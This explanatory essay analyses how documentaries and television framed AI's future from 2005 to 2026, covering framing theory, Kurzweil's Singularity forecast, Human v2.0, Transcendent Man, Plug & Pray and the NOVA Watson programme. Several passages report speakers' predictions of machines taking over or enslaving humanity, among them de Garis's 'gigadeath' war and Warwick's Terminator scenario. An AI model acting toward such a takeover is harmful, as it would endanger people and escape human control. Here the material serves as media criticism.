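# How documentaries and television have framed the future of AI, from 2005 to 2026

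## What framing means, and how AI was presented in 2005

Documentaries and television programmes about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, are a small genre that has grown fast since the mid-2000s. The early films centred on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects people to merge with their machines. Later film-makers worked alongside the companies that build AI, or investigated biased software and surveillance, and in 2026 several considered whether AI could wipe out humanity. British and American viewers could already watch warnings about murderous machines in 2006, so the early broadcasts don't fit well with the common account of this history as a move from hope to fear.

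Directors cannot film the future, so they film laboratories, conferences and people talking. The future that viewers imagine depends on which footage the director picks and how the editor arranges it. Communication scholars call this selection and arrangement framing.

### How a frame works

Framing a subject means selecting and emphasising parts of it in a way that shows an audience what it is about, who is responsible and what to do about it. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), frames define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news of the cold war did all four at once. Reporters treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them and favoured American support for the other side. Omissions matter too, because an audience can hardly weigh a rival explanation it never hears.

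Suppose two editors have the same ninety seconds of laboratory footage, in which a computer reads signals from electrodes in a monkey's brain and a mechanical arm moves. One editor opens with a paralysed teenager, cuts to the monkey, interviews a neurologist and closes on the teenager's parents. The other opens with a rat that a scientist steers by remote control, cuts to the monkey, interviews a lawyer about military funding and closes on the monkey's face.

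| | Cure story | Threat story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Paralysis cuts people off from the world | Machines can now reach into a brain |
| Cause | Injury, and research that moves too slowly | Military money and a lack of rules |
| Judgement | The scientists are helping | The scientists are reckless |
| Remedy | Pay for human trials | Restrict the work |

Neither editor has to lie, and the ninety seconds are identical. If viewers of the two versions formed different opinions, that would be an emphasis framing effect, which is a change in opinion caused by stressing one consideration over others.

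Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separated this from the equivalency framing effect, in which people respond differently to two logically identical statements. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When they offered a programme that would certainly save 200, 72 percent of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 would die, 78 percent took the gamble. Documentaries seldom work like that, because their makers choose among different true things, and a viewer whose opinion shifts may have met a consideration that deserved some weight. Partly because frames can inform people in this way, Druckman concluded that people mostly use them sensibly, with only isolated cases of incompetence.

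The monkey footage is an invented case, but *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports a similar experiment. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who watched a story about free speech expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who watched a story about public disorder. The stories changed how important participants thought public order was. But as Entman warned, a frame does not guarantee an effect, because viewers bring their own mental categories with them. Only experiments can show how much a given film about AI influences viewers.

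### Who gets to speak, and when

Programmes present frames through the people they feature. A person has standing on a subject when journalists treat them as worth quoting. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Standing* that the chances of gaining it are unequal, because some people are better prepared and keener to speak, and the habits of news gathering favour some speakers over others. Programme makers covering AI can find an inventor with a book to promote more easily than a philosopher who thinks the question is badly put.

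Journalists usually try to avoid one-sided framing by balancing opposing views, but this can go wrong. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. This is hard to judge for forecasts, since nobody in 2005 could check a claim about 2045, though a director could still check the reasoning behind it. Entman described a less obvious failure, in which reporters follow the rules of objectivity and include scattered opposing facts but leave the dominant frame untouched. For example, a film might give a sceptic fifteen seconds on a technical detail without letting them dispute its main claims.

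Five questions bring out most of this in any film or broadcast about AI:

1. Who speaks, and from which profession? An engineer, a chief executive and a civil-rights lawyer will see different problems in one system.
2. Who paid for the film or gave access to its subjects? A company that opens its offices may get a warmer portrait without asking for one.
3. Where do the critics come in the running order?
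4. Does anyone answer or challenge them on screen, and does anyone challenge the enthusiasts?
5. What does the film ask the viewer to do: admire, worry, vote, sign something, change a phone setting, or nothing at all?

Running order matters because a broadcast audience sees the material in the order and at the pace the editor chose. Entman named placement and repetition among the ways to make a point stand out. In an old survey that Druckman recounted, 36 percent of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them report as they saw fit. The figure was 73 percent among people who had just answered the same question about American reporters in a country like Russia, because the earlier question had made them think about fairness. Similarly, a sceptic who appears in the opening minutes of a programme gives viewers a standard for judging the forecast that follows.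 If the sceptic appears forty minutes in, viewers may already have accepted the forecast.

The last word has a different advantage because nobody on screen can reply to it. An editor who ends on a hopeful inventor lets that inventor answer every critic in the film. The survey result does not measure this, and answering two questions is very different from watching an hour of television, so the case for the last word rests more on how editing works than on data.

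### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil had strong credentials. He had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and a reviewer for the Cato Institute noted that he had received a National Medal of Technology and Innovation and had worked on AI for 61 years by 2025. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave broadcasters a story about the future that included a date. He used "the Singularity" to mean a coming period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently alters human life.

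The argument rests on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology, like biological evolution, progresses exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. In his parable, the lily pads on a pond double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, then cover the rest of the pond and kill the fish.

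Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hence his claim that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. He estimated that the new century would bring around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A smooth curve gives (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or nearly 15,000, so his figure is high but of the right order of magnitude if the doubling holds.

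Kurzweil's argument depends on whether his law of accelerating returns holds. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he used the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, but a trend cannot prove that it will continue. The forum discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* includes the common complaint that he picked only technologies that fit, and the fair reply that this complaint is not much use without specific counterexamples. The name "Singularity" slightly overstates the mathematics. A function has a singularity where it breaks down, usually by going to infinity, whereas an exponential curve is finite at every point. Kurzweil conceded this and said that the growth would look like a rupture only to people without machine enhancement.

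Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is less certain than his law of accelerating returns. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument and traces the date to a projection of hardware prices combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to upend society. The projection has a thousand dollars buying about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. If yearly spending stayed at its mid-2000s level of 10¹¹ dollars, new machines would add 10²⁵ computations per second each year. This calculation leaves out the software, which Kurzweil expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He also forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, meaning that a judge in conversation could not tell it from a person.

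Later films use terms that overlap with Kurzweil's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he called "strong AI", is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

In Entman's terms, the problem in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* is that the body is frail and the brain is slow, the cause is biology, and the remedy is to merge with technology. Kurzweil called the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, but he also promised that people would live as long as they wanted. Penguin Random House promoted the book as optimistic, quoting the Los Angeles Times on "a breathtakingly better world". But the book also has a chapter on peril, with sections on existential risks and on protection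 from "unfriendly" strong AI.

### Warnings that shared the forecast

The best-known warning had grown out of Kurzweil's own work. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and took away part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's previous book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) described reading a passage in the manuscript about how people might drift into depending on machines until they could no longer switch them off. Joy learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning.

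Joy's own argument centered on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a microscopic robot might copy itself, and making one would take knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. Small groups could then do what had once required a state. Joy did not dispute the pace of progress. By 2030 he expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to make Kurzweil's dreams possible. Kurzweil recalled a 2003 conference where he thought mainly he and Joy grasped exponential change, though they disagreed about what it meant.

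Hugo de Garis designed neural networks, which are software loosely modelled on brain cells. According to Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006), his 2005 book predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines, with so many deaths that he called it "gigadeath".

Brown and Duguid took a third position, which was less suited to television. Replying to Joy, they recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear plant in every home, pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and each side waited to say "I told you so." Their criticism applies to Kurzweil as much as to Joy.

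### Television from 2004 to 2006

Broadcasters could easily present AI as a threat because films had done so for decades. A researcher who examined more than fifty fiction films for The Conversation (2024) and a book found that the fear of AI rebelling and taking over had remained remarkably constant since the 1950s. In December 2004 the American channel HISTORY (2004) included robots, cyborgs and runaway nanotechnology among its doomsday threats, alongside nuclear weapons. ABC's special *Last Days on Earth*, shown in August 2006, counted down the most likely ways for human life to end and included a takeover by AI. Video Detective's *The Last Days on Earth* (2006) lists de Garis in the cast alongside Stephen Hawking and Al Gore.

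Two months later the BBC's science series Horizon showed *Human v2.0*. The Wellcome Collection's library record, *Human version 2.0* (2006), lists it as a fifty-minute programme broadcast on BBC2 on 24 October 2006. The programme's writer and producer, Van Der Pool, set the hope of downloading minds into computers against the fear that ultra-intelligent machines would destroy the human race.

The speakers included Kurzweil, de Garis and several working scientists. Miguel Nicolelis was trying to use a monkey's brain signals to move a mechanical arm, John Chapin had built a remote-controlled rat, and Philip Kennedy had connected a paralysed teenager, Eric Ramsey, to a computer in the hope of letting him speak. The catalogue credits the BBC and no partner company. In The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006), the journalist Andrew Orlowski wrote that the programme presented Kurzweil as the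 guru, then de Garis as the worried opponent, then the Unabomber.

Orlowski's review is scornful throughout, but he identified the weakness of that arrangement. He wrote that Kurzweil's claims "went unchallenged" and that de Garis was a false opponent, who accepted the forecast and merely disliked it. In the library summary of the programme, both camps agree that the new kind of human is inevitable, which supports his point. The Wellcome record mentions sceptics, but groups them with the fearful. Orlowski named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Mary Midgley as strong contributors to the field. He also noted that the programme credited Gordon Moore of Intel with claiming that computers double in power every year, when Moore's observation was about the number of transistors on a chip. Orlowski's confidence that the Singularity was receding because software was getting worse now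 looks less justified.

Another viewer had nearly the opposite complaint. In the blog post *Human, Version 2.0 (BBC film)* (2008), someone sympathetic to human enhancement objected that eerie music, near-horrific images and long extracts from Kaczynski made the scientists look naive and left newcomers afraid. Entman's point about what viewers bring with them explains part of the disagreement. The film itself probably explains the rest, because what was said favoured the forecast while the pictures and music suggested menace. According to the blogger, viewers could vote on the BBC's website for either Kurzweil's predictions or de Garis's, which left no option for people who believed neither.

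### Devices that recur

*Human v2.0* kept returning to silent children in a forest, and its underlying question was what makes a human. Twenty years later, documentaries still commonly end with that question. *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026* (anlen and Cizek, 2026), a column for Documentary magazine, lists this ending as one of nine signs that a film reinforces the AI industry's myths instead of examining them.

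Several of the nine concern the people on screen: the regretful former technology executive, the circle of white men who all know one another and appear as "AI experts", and the new father who muses about the nature of intelligence over his baby. Others concern the use of AI in production, such as dream sequences made with image generators, scripts supposedly written entirely by AI, and the promise of access to a dead or beloved figure's collected wisdom. The columnists also distrust game-like set-ups in which people play both themselves and fictional characters who must save the world from AI. They are also tired of constantly hearing that the genie is out of the bottle or that someone has opened Pandora's box.

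The column is criticism and partly a joke. anlen and Cizek name no films, admit that they could not see every one, and give no counts, saying only that each device turned up more than once. The column is useful for showing where to look for framing. The regretful executive affects who has standing to speak, because the film treats having built AI as the qualification for judging it. The genie and Pandora's box affect which remedies seem possible, because once a speaker has said that nobody can put AI back, a viewer has little left to ask for.

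## Transcendent Man and Plug and Pray: two films about Ray Kurzweil's forecast

In the late 2000s, an American and a German film crew each recorded Ray Kurzweil predicting that people would merge with their machines and stop dying. Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* (2009) is an admiring portrait of Kurzweil. Jens Schanze's *Plug & Pray* (2010) centers on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who thought that future would be a mistake, and presents Kurzweil as his opponent. Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appears in both. Kurzweil's forecast is nearly the same in the two films, which differ mainly in how the directors treat his critics.

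### How the Ptolemys made their film

Felicia Ptolemy, the producer of *Transcendent Man*, says in *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man*, an essay for the Sundance Institute, that the project began in 2006. The film-makers had read *The Singularity Is Near* and thought it the most profound and inspiring work they had ever come across. They pitched a film to Kurzweil, who quickly agreed and licensed the rights to his book. For two years they followed him to more than 25 cities in five countries, filmed him at work, met his family and friends, and interviewed over 70 colleagues and other thinkers. By her account, Kurzweil had no creative input. He first saw the film two weeks before its premiere at the Tribeca festival in New York in 2009, too late for any changes.

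Kurzweil's lack of a veto probably mattered less than it might seem, because the film-makers admired him before filming began, needed his time, his relatives and his book, and owed their investors a film people would pay to watch. In *Film review*, for Variety, Andrew Barker (2009) called the film well made and insightful but wished it weren't "so transparently on his side". He also expected it to raise Kurzweil's speaking fees.

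Editing gave Ptolemy a great deal of freedom. The film runs 83 minutes, so even if Kurzweil had not spoken at all, its 70 interviewees would have averaged only about 70 seconds each.

### How they sold it

Tribeca went well, but the film reached the market during the financial crisis. Distributors told the producers that they loved it but couldn't take it, so the Ptolemys sold it themselves, with help from the talent agency WME. From February 2011 they toured it through New York, San Jose, Los Angeles, Washington, Boston, San Francisco and London. At every stop, Kurzweil gave a live presentation before the film, and he and the director took questions afterward. Audiences therefore heard Kurzweil in person both before and after they saw his critics on screen.

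The producers of Transcendent Man did much of their advertising through television. Felicia Ptolemy lists interviews on Charlie Rose, Fox News, CNN, MSNBC and Bloomberg, along with the comedy and talk shows of Stephen Colbert, Jimmy Kimmel and Bill Maher. In the week of the New York launch, Time magazine ran a cover story on Kurzweil and the Singularity that mentioned the film. The producers could see sales jump on their tracking software after each national appearance, and Ptolemy also describes the software as a way to watch "Ray's ideas" entering the zeitgeist.

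The largest event, that August, was *Transcendent Man LIVE*, a discussion at Lincoln Center in New York that was broadcast to over 500 cinemas in 49 states. Kurzweil and the director appeared with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, physicist Michio Kaku, inventor Dean Kamen and wellness author Deepak Chopra. Al Gore, Elon Musk and others made special appearances. The guest list included none of the film's main critics.

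She also reports that the film spent 13 weeks as the second-ranked documentary on iTunes, and that more than 100,000 people rated it on Netflix in 90 days. These figures come from a producer of the film, and they measure its reach, not how many viewers came away expecting a Singularity.

### The critics in Transcendent Man

Much of the film concerns Kurzweil's father, Fredric, a composer who died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil keeps his father's papers in storage and hopes that future technology will combine them with DNA and other people's memories to make a replica of Fredric. Several of the objections in the film are to this plan and the promise of endless life more than to the forecast about AI.

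Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, accepts the exponential curves and objects mainly to the timing. *The Immortalist*, Shermer's (2011) review in the journal Science, quotes him as saying that the precursors of the necessary technologies "simply are not here", and that Kurzweil's longing for his dead father, though heartwarming, won't bring him back. Kelly imagines Kurzweil dying in forty years with his hope unfulfilled. *Transgressive Man*, a profile in the Google publication Think with Google, reports that Kelly also finds it "convenient" that the Singularity should arrive just in time for Kurzweil to benefit. Kurzweil would turn 97 in 2045, the year he forecasts for the Singularity, so he needs medicine to improve fast enough to keep him alive until then.

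Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, politely questions the feasibility of Kurzweil's forecast. He says Kurzweil takes steps and principles of extrapolation that everybody accepts and shows that "they lead to things that nobody agrees on". A supporter could take this as praise, because if every step is sound, the audience's shock is no objection to the conclusion. A critic could take it to mean that small doubts add up. If an argument has ten steps, each independently 90 percent likely to hold, all ten hold only about 35 percent of the time. Gershenfeld doesn't name a weak step in the remark that reviewers quote, so viewers have to choose between the two readings.

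William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford University, objects on ethical and religious grounds. He calls for more moderation about biology than Kurzweil shows, and says on camera that he is a practising Christian and that "death is conquered spiritually". If Hurlbut is right, Kurzweil could be correct about every date and still misunderstand what death is.

The other two critics talk about danger. Hugo de Garis, who had appeared as the worried opponent in the BBC's *Human v2.0*, was by then running an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University in China. He repeats his prediction of a war over whether to build godlike machines. Kurzweil replied in Think with Google that such a war would resemble the American military fighting the Amish.

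Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had put electrodes in his own arm and used his nerve signals to move a robot hand. He warns of what he calls the Terminator scenario, in which intelligent machines take charge and people become their slaves or disappear. He explained his reasoning more fully in Vice's *Man as Machine*, an interview from around the time of the film's release. In his view, people can relax if they believe that the human brain is the best there is and machines can only copy it, but anyone who believes that machines could have a different and stronger intelligence, and make their own decisions, has to treat the apocalypse as realistic. He thought the great majority of AI researchers held the second view, and that some kept quiet about what followed because it was "not politically OK".

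The admiring 2009 film thus included two working researchers describing catastrophe, as well as Chuck Missler, a Christian radio host who expected Armageddon within a generation. But Warwick proposed the same remedy as Kurzweil. He told Vice that the responsible course was to upgrade humans by joining them to machines, and that research should concentrate on this. De Garis, as in the BBC programme, assumes that godlike machines will be built. Viewers who believed either man would have become more afraid of the future Kurzweil predicted, but no more doubtful that it was coming.

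### Whether anyone argues with Kurzweil

*The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, John Rennie's article in Scientific American, made the most specific complaint. Rennie granted that the film lets Kurzweil's respectful critics air their disagreements, but objected that it never shows anyone arguing directly with him, so viewers can't tell who has the better case. Rennie was not neutral, and acknowledged that he had published his own unflattering assessment of Kurzweil's predictions. Still, readers can easily check his complaint against descriptions of particular scenes.

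The film's website, *TRANSCENDENT MAN*, advertises "dialogues" about potential threats with de Garis, Warwick, Kelly and others. They are speaking with Ptolemy, the director, so the exchanges are less of a rebuttal than the word "dialogues" suggests.

Kurzweil does face hostility in one scene. On a call-in programme, a caller from Oak Ridge, the American government laboratory, labels him a crackpot but gives him no argument to answer. The film then seems to freeze on his sad face, which creates sympathy for him. When an audience member in New York asked why the word had hurt him, Kurzweil replied, "The film didn't show my actual reaction," a rare case of a subject publicly disowning an edit that flattered him. Ptolemy, who was also on stage, said nothing.

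In another scene Kurzweil tells Colin Powell, the former American secretary of state, that solar energy is doubling in efficiency every two years and needs only eight more doublings to meet all of America's energy needs. Powell is cautiously optimistic at first but gradually becomes sceptical, according to Think with Google, and Kurzweil carries on. Efficiency cannot double eight times, because a panel that converts a tenth of the sunlight falling on it would reach 80 percent after three doublings. Kurzweil presumably meant total output. At the rate he gave, solar power would have met all of America's energy needs by the mid-2020s, but it still supplies only a modest part of them.

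Rennie's charge therefore holds up well. The reviewers who defended the film's balance mostly pointed to the presence of critics. In a Video Librarian notice also titled *Transcendent Man*, Cassady found a wide spectrum of opinion in the film and no "rubber-stamp affirmation". Shermer called the portrayal "unmistakably positive" but credited Ptolemy with including critics from both science and religion. Both are right that the film includes critics, but neither describes a scene in which a critic puts a point to Kurzweil and he has to answer it.

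Such an exchange did take place in print, when Think with Google put Kelly's objection to Kurzweil. He agreed that the precursors were missing and said that Kelly was "thinking linearly". Seven years into the Human Genome Project, he recalled, scientists had completed one percent of the genome, and people concluded that the rest would take centuries, but it took only seven more years. His lily pond example uses the same arithmetic.

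The genome example is a good answer to doubts about slow progress, because the researchers knew what they were counting and already had a method that worked slowly. Kelly objects that for some of Kurzweil's hopes, above all the return of the dead, nobody has reached even the first percent, so there is no progress to double. Kurzweil could have replied that people can count the computing power needed to simulate a mind. Two minutes of this exchange on screen would have shown viewers where the two men disagree.

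Since then, AI has moved much closer to the human-level machine that Kurzweil forecast for 2029, but nobody has found a way to stop ageing. At the New York screening, he said that 86 percent of his past predictions were correct. When pressed for a wrong one, he named self-driving cars, which he had expected to be common by then, but added that Google's test cars had already covered more than 225,000 kilometres. Rennie thought this showed that Kurzweil treats his errors as predictions that haven't come true yet. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so Kurzweil was right about where the technology was heading but wrong about when it would arrive, which is almost exactly Kelly's criticism of him.

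### What a sympathetic viewer saw

The warmest review came from David Cowan, a venture capitalist who attended a screening at the invitation of Kurzweil's son Ethan and called the film brilliant in MIT Technology Review. His review is also the most useful evidence of the order in which the film presents its material, because it describes how his opinion of the critics changed as he watched. At first, Hurlbut and the professor from a Chinese university, evidently de Garis, seemed "so much more grounded than Kurzweil". Then their criticism intensified. Cowan wondered who the madman was by the end, when de Garis was "rambling on" about robot wars and Hurlbut had explained that he was a Christian.

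Cowan was only one invited guest, and he claimed to speak for the whole audience, but his account fits the earlier point about placement. A critic who sounds measured in the first half and eccentric in the second helps the forecaster more than no critic would, because viewers feel they have heard the other side and can dismiss it.

The late scene that made Hurlbut less credible to the investor could appeal to someone who already disliked the forecast. In Resilience's *Kurzweil* (2011), Kurt Cobb, who writes about energy and the environment, said that a neuroscientist interviewed late in the film, almost certainly Hurlbut, best summed up Kurzweil's error. Cobb considered death a spiritual problem with no technological solution.

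The film also dwells on Kurzweil's grief. It shows him wiping away a tear at his father's grave and going through old papers, with a score by Philip Glass, and it follows him through open-heart surgery. Shermer thought the film was meant to uplift but found it sad. Reason's *Briefly Noted* complained that it put too much weight on Kurzweil's psychological motives and too little on how the technology would work. Rennie, by contrast, objected that Ptolemy invites viewers to suspect that Kurzweil's faith in immortality is a defence against fear of death, but never asks him about it.

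These complaints are compatible. The biography offers a personal explanation for Kurzweil's forecast, but knowing that he misses his father doesn't show whether computers will match people by 2029. Meanwhile, Rennie's technical objections don't appear on screen. Many biologists think it is nonsensical to say that evolution speeds up exponentially as technology does, and neuroscientists have raised extensive objections to the idea of uploading a mind.

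The film ends with Kurzweil's answer to whether God exists: "I would say, 'Not yet.'" Cowan called this his favourite part, and Rennie thought the wit almost hid the immodesty.

### Weizenbaum in Plug and Pray

Schanze first planned a portrait of the critic, Weizenbaum, and later widened its scope, according to *Alte Liebe rostet* (Hutter, 2011), a review in the German weekly Jungle World. The entry *Plug & Pray* in a German film database gives the working title as *Der Zauberlehrling*, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", after Goethe's poem about a pupil who starts a spell and can't stop it. Schanze filmed in Berlin, Boston, Genoa, Munich and Osaka. Weizenbaum died in March 2008, before the film was finished.

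Joseph Weizenbaum had unusual authority as a critic of computers because he had helped develop them. His family fled Berlin in 1936, when he was thirteen. As a student assistant in Detroit, he helped build one of the early computers, and he recalls this in the film as one of the great moments of his life. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that held typed conversations by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences back into questions. The program understood nothing, and it disturbed him that people talked to it as though it did. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that AI might be possible but argued that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

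That concession is important for understanding him in the film. Kelly asks when the machines will come, de Garis asks who will die when they do, and Weizenbaum asks why anyone wants them. Hutter describes Weizenbaum's question as the centre of the film, and says that asking it made him permanently unpopular at MIT.

According to Labocine's summary of *Plug and Pray*, his first reason is that the more responsibility people hand to computers, the more their idea of humanity changes, until they see themselves as mere machines. Even a fairly stupid program, far short of superintelligence, can cause this if people defer to it and start describing their own judgement as a poor version of what it does. Kurzweil gives an example in the same film when he remarks, smiling at his desk, that we update our software every few months although our bodies have had no update for thousands of years. He treats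 the brain as a hard disk that regrettably keeps losing data, and would like a backup.

In *Plug and Pray*, Weizenbaum also tells an audience that "man is not computable", a line that Cassady's review for Video Librarian quotes as the heart of Weizenbaum's distaste. If he meant that no program will ever do what people do, AI's progress since 2010 has made the prediction less plausible. He could also have meant that describing someone as a computation leaves out what matters about them. The second reading fits better with what he had conceded in 1976, that AI might be possible, and no benchmark can settle whether that claim about people is true.

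Weizenbaum also objected, from the 1960s, to MIT's ties with the military, which he said still paid for a large part of AI research. Schanze follows this up with military projects in America and Germany, whose planners envisaged combat robots and drones in wide use by 2030. The prototypes of the time were less capable. The programme note for *Plug & Pray* from DOK.fest München, the Munich documentary festival, describes intelligent military vehicles failing to find their way through a cornfield.

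### The objection to a blanket critique

Schanze reverses Ptolemy's running order. His film opens with Weizenbaum in his living room with a laptop, gently mocking the promises of computer technology, and Kurzweil appears after him as the antagonist. Viewers therefore hear the question about purpose first and can ask it of every laboratory that follows. Hutter noticed a drawback to this opening. Viewers who don't recognise Weizenbaum see an old man being sceptical about computers, with no obvious reason to find that interesting, and learn only later what he built.

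Schanze lets the researchers talk without commentary. Hutter thought this was the film's greatest merit, because the researchers expose their own assumptions. In the DVD extras, Schanze says that every active scientist he filmed seemed to have no time and to be completely absorbed in the work. The online magazine Telepolis accused him of making them look unreflective. Hutter defended him against the charge of fashionable technophobia and said that Schanze wanted people to stop leaving life's important questions to elites. That asks more of viewers than anything in *Transcendent Man*, but it doesn't specify which decisions people should take back, or how.

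Hutter's own criticism was that Schanze runs together several subjects that need separate arguments. He argued that scientists in many fields have always done uncritical work for the military, but that robots that decide for themselves whom to kill are new and deserve their own debate. He saw far less to criticize in machines that help sick or disabled people, and he treated whether humans and robots should merge into one species as a separate question. The Munich festival's note combines several of these subjects in one sentence, which lists killing enemies, minding children and caring for the old as jobs that robots might take over.

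The film's suspicion is so broad that a researcher can answer it with any one sound point. Kurzweil says that human beings have always gone beyond their natural limits, and Hutter concedes that he is right. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who has built a robot copy of himself, says that Japanese culture grants a soul even to stones, and asks who really has a will anyway. Neither reply addresses autonomous weapons or the handing of decisions to machines. Both men come across well because they answer a vague accusation with a specific point. A narrower charge, such as that one laboratory took defence money for a robot meant to choose its own targets, would have been harder to answer.

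Cassady had a related reaction, writing that beside Kurzweil and Ishiguro, Weizenbaum seems like "a frail King Canute ordering back the sea". In the older version of the story, Canute gives the order to teach his flatterers that a king's power has limits, which is closer to what Weizenbaum was doing. But Schanze's casting encourages Cassady's impression, because it sets a man at the end of his life, arguing about meaning, against energetic people demonstrating machines, and moving machines work well on film. Rennie's complaint also applies here, at least in part, because the film creates the duel between Weizenbaum and Kurzweil largely through editing.

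Far fewer people had the chance to see *Plug & Pray* than *Transcendent Man*, although it won the Bavarian Film Award for best documentary and screened at 27 festivals. When Video Librarian reviewed the two films for American libraries, *Transcendent Man* cost $29.95 on DVD and *Plug & Pray*, in an edition with public screening rights, cost $295. Kurzweil continued to appear in films by directors who shared his optimism and directors who didn't, including *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), which was made to alarm its audience.

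## Watson, AlphaGo and The Thinking Game: broadcasts and films made with the developer

Companies that build AI could offer film-makers projects to film, whereas Kurzweil's forecast had given them only a future date for people to discuss. In 2011 the American computer company IBM entered a machine in the television quiz Jeopardy!, and in 2016 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, challenged one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind then spent years trying to predict the shapes of proteins. Film crews followed all three projects from inside the companies.

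These are developer-access films, meaning their makers depended on the cooperation, money or distribution of the organisation they portrayed. A contest suits such films because it has rules that viewers know, a score and a known end date. The engineers become heroes because they have worked for years and might fail in public. In Entman's terms, the problem is that the machine isn't good enough yet, the cause is that the task is hard, the judgement is admiration for people who persist, and the remedy is more work. A scientific quest has the same parts, with nature as the opponent.

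The opponent also takes the place a critic might otherwise have had. A quiz champion competes against the machine, but nobody asks the champion whether a hospital should buy it. The contest replaces that broader question, which is hard to film, with the question of who will win. Viewers who see the machine win may feel they have learned the answer to both.

### Watson and the NOVA programme

IBM won enormous publicity in 1997, when its computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Aventine's podcast *And the winner is…Watson!*, presented by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, traces the follow-up, Watson, to a restaurant in 2004. An IBM executive there noticed everyone crowding around the televisions to watch Ken Jennings on his way to winning 74 games of Jeopardy! in a row. The IBM researcher David Ferrucci took on the project when nobody else would, and asked his team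 not to publish any papers for four years.

The machine they built, Watson, turned each clue into something like a multiple-choice question. It broke the clue into parts, predicted what type of thing the answer was, and generated perhaps a thousand candidates. It then searched its stored documents for evidence about each one and scored them. The team used thousands of old clues to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Watson also estimated its confidence, because a wrong answer on Jeopardy! costs money. For a clue about the liquid that splits when a cell divides, the candidates included organelle, blood and mitochondria as well as the right answer, cytoplasm. Marcus points out that Watson did not understand what cell division was.

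Julia Cort and Michael Bicks (2011) wrote *Smartest Machine on Earth* for NOVA, the science series on the American public broadcaster PBS. It aired on 9 February 2011, five days before the first episode of the match. PBS's press release for that evening, *From Animal Intelligence to Artificial Intelligence*, lists NOVA's funders as the businessman David H. Koch, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and viewers. IBM is not among them, but it contributed access that PBS advertised as "unprecedented". The A.V. Club's review, *Nova*, still called the programme "geeky-brainiac cross-promotion", and the timing makes that hard to dispute.

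NOVA showed Watson failing. One practice clue concerned the 18th-century flag that American navy ships flew as a symbol of the war on terrorism, and Watson answered, "What is September 11, 2001 attacks?" When the practice host made fun of such mistakes, Ferrucci protested that the host was mocking "a defenseless computer that represents people with real feelings". The scene is funny and puts the audience on the engineers' side. The programme also presented Weizenbaum's ELIZA as an early attempt at conversation.

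Several outside scientists took part, including Patrick Winston of MIT. The outsiders NOVA interviewed for its website were friendly. In NOVA's *Watson on Jeopardy!*, Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, guessed that people could relax about machines taking over "for a few hundred years". Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University agreed, noting that computers still couldn't reliably tell a cat from a dog in a picture. Software could do that within about three years. Von Ahn also imagined telling a computer that his head and feet hurt and getting a correct diagnosis, so some of the promise of medical uses came from an independent scientist. Ferrucci said IBM was already looking at medicine.

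Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was more doubtful. In PBS NewsHour's *A: This Computer Could Defeat You at Jeopardy!*, he said there was still no machine that could solve "everyday commonsensical problems". Kurzweil, on the same programme, admired Watson's handling of puns and metaphors. Ferrucci was closer to Minsky's view, and said that compared with the many ways people learn, his team was "just scratching the surface".

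### The match at IBM

Jeopardy! had already recorded the match when NOVA's programme aired, so IBM knew the result before PBS viewers did. Aventine describes about a hundred people in an auditorium at IBM's research laboratory in January 2011, all sworn to secrecy.

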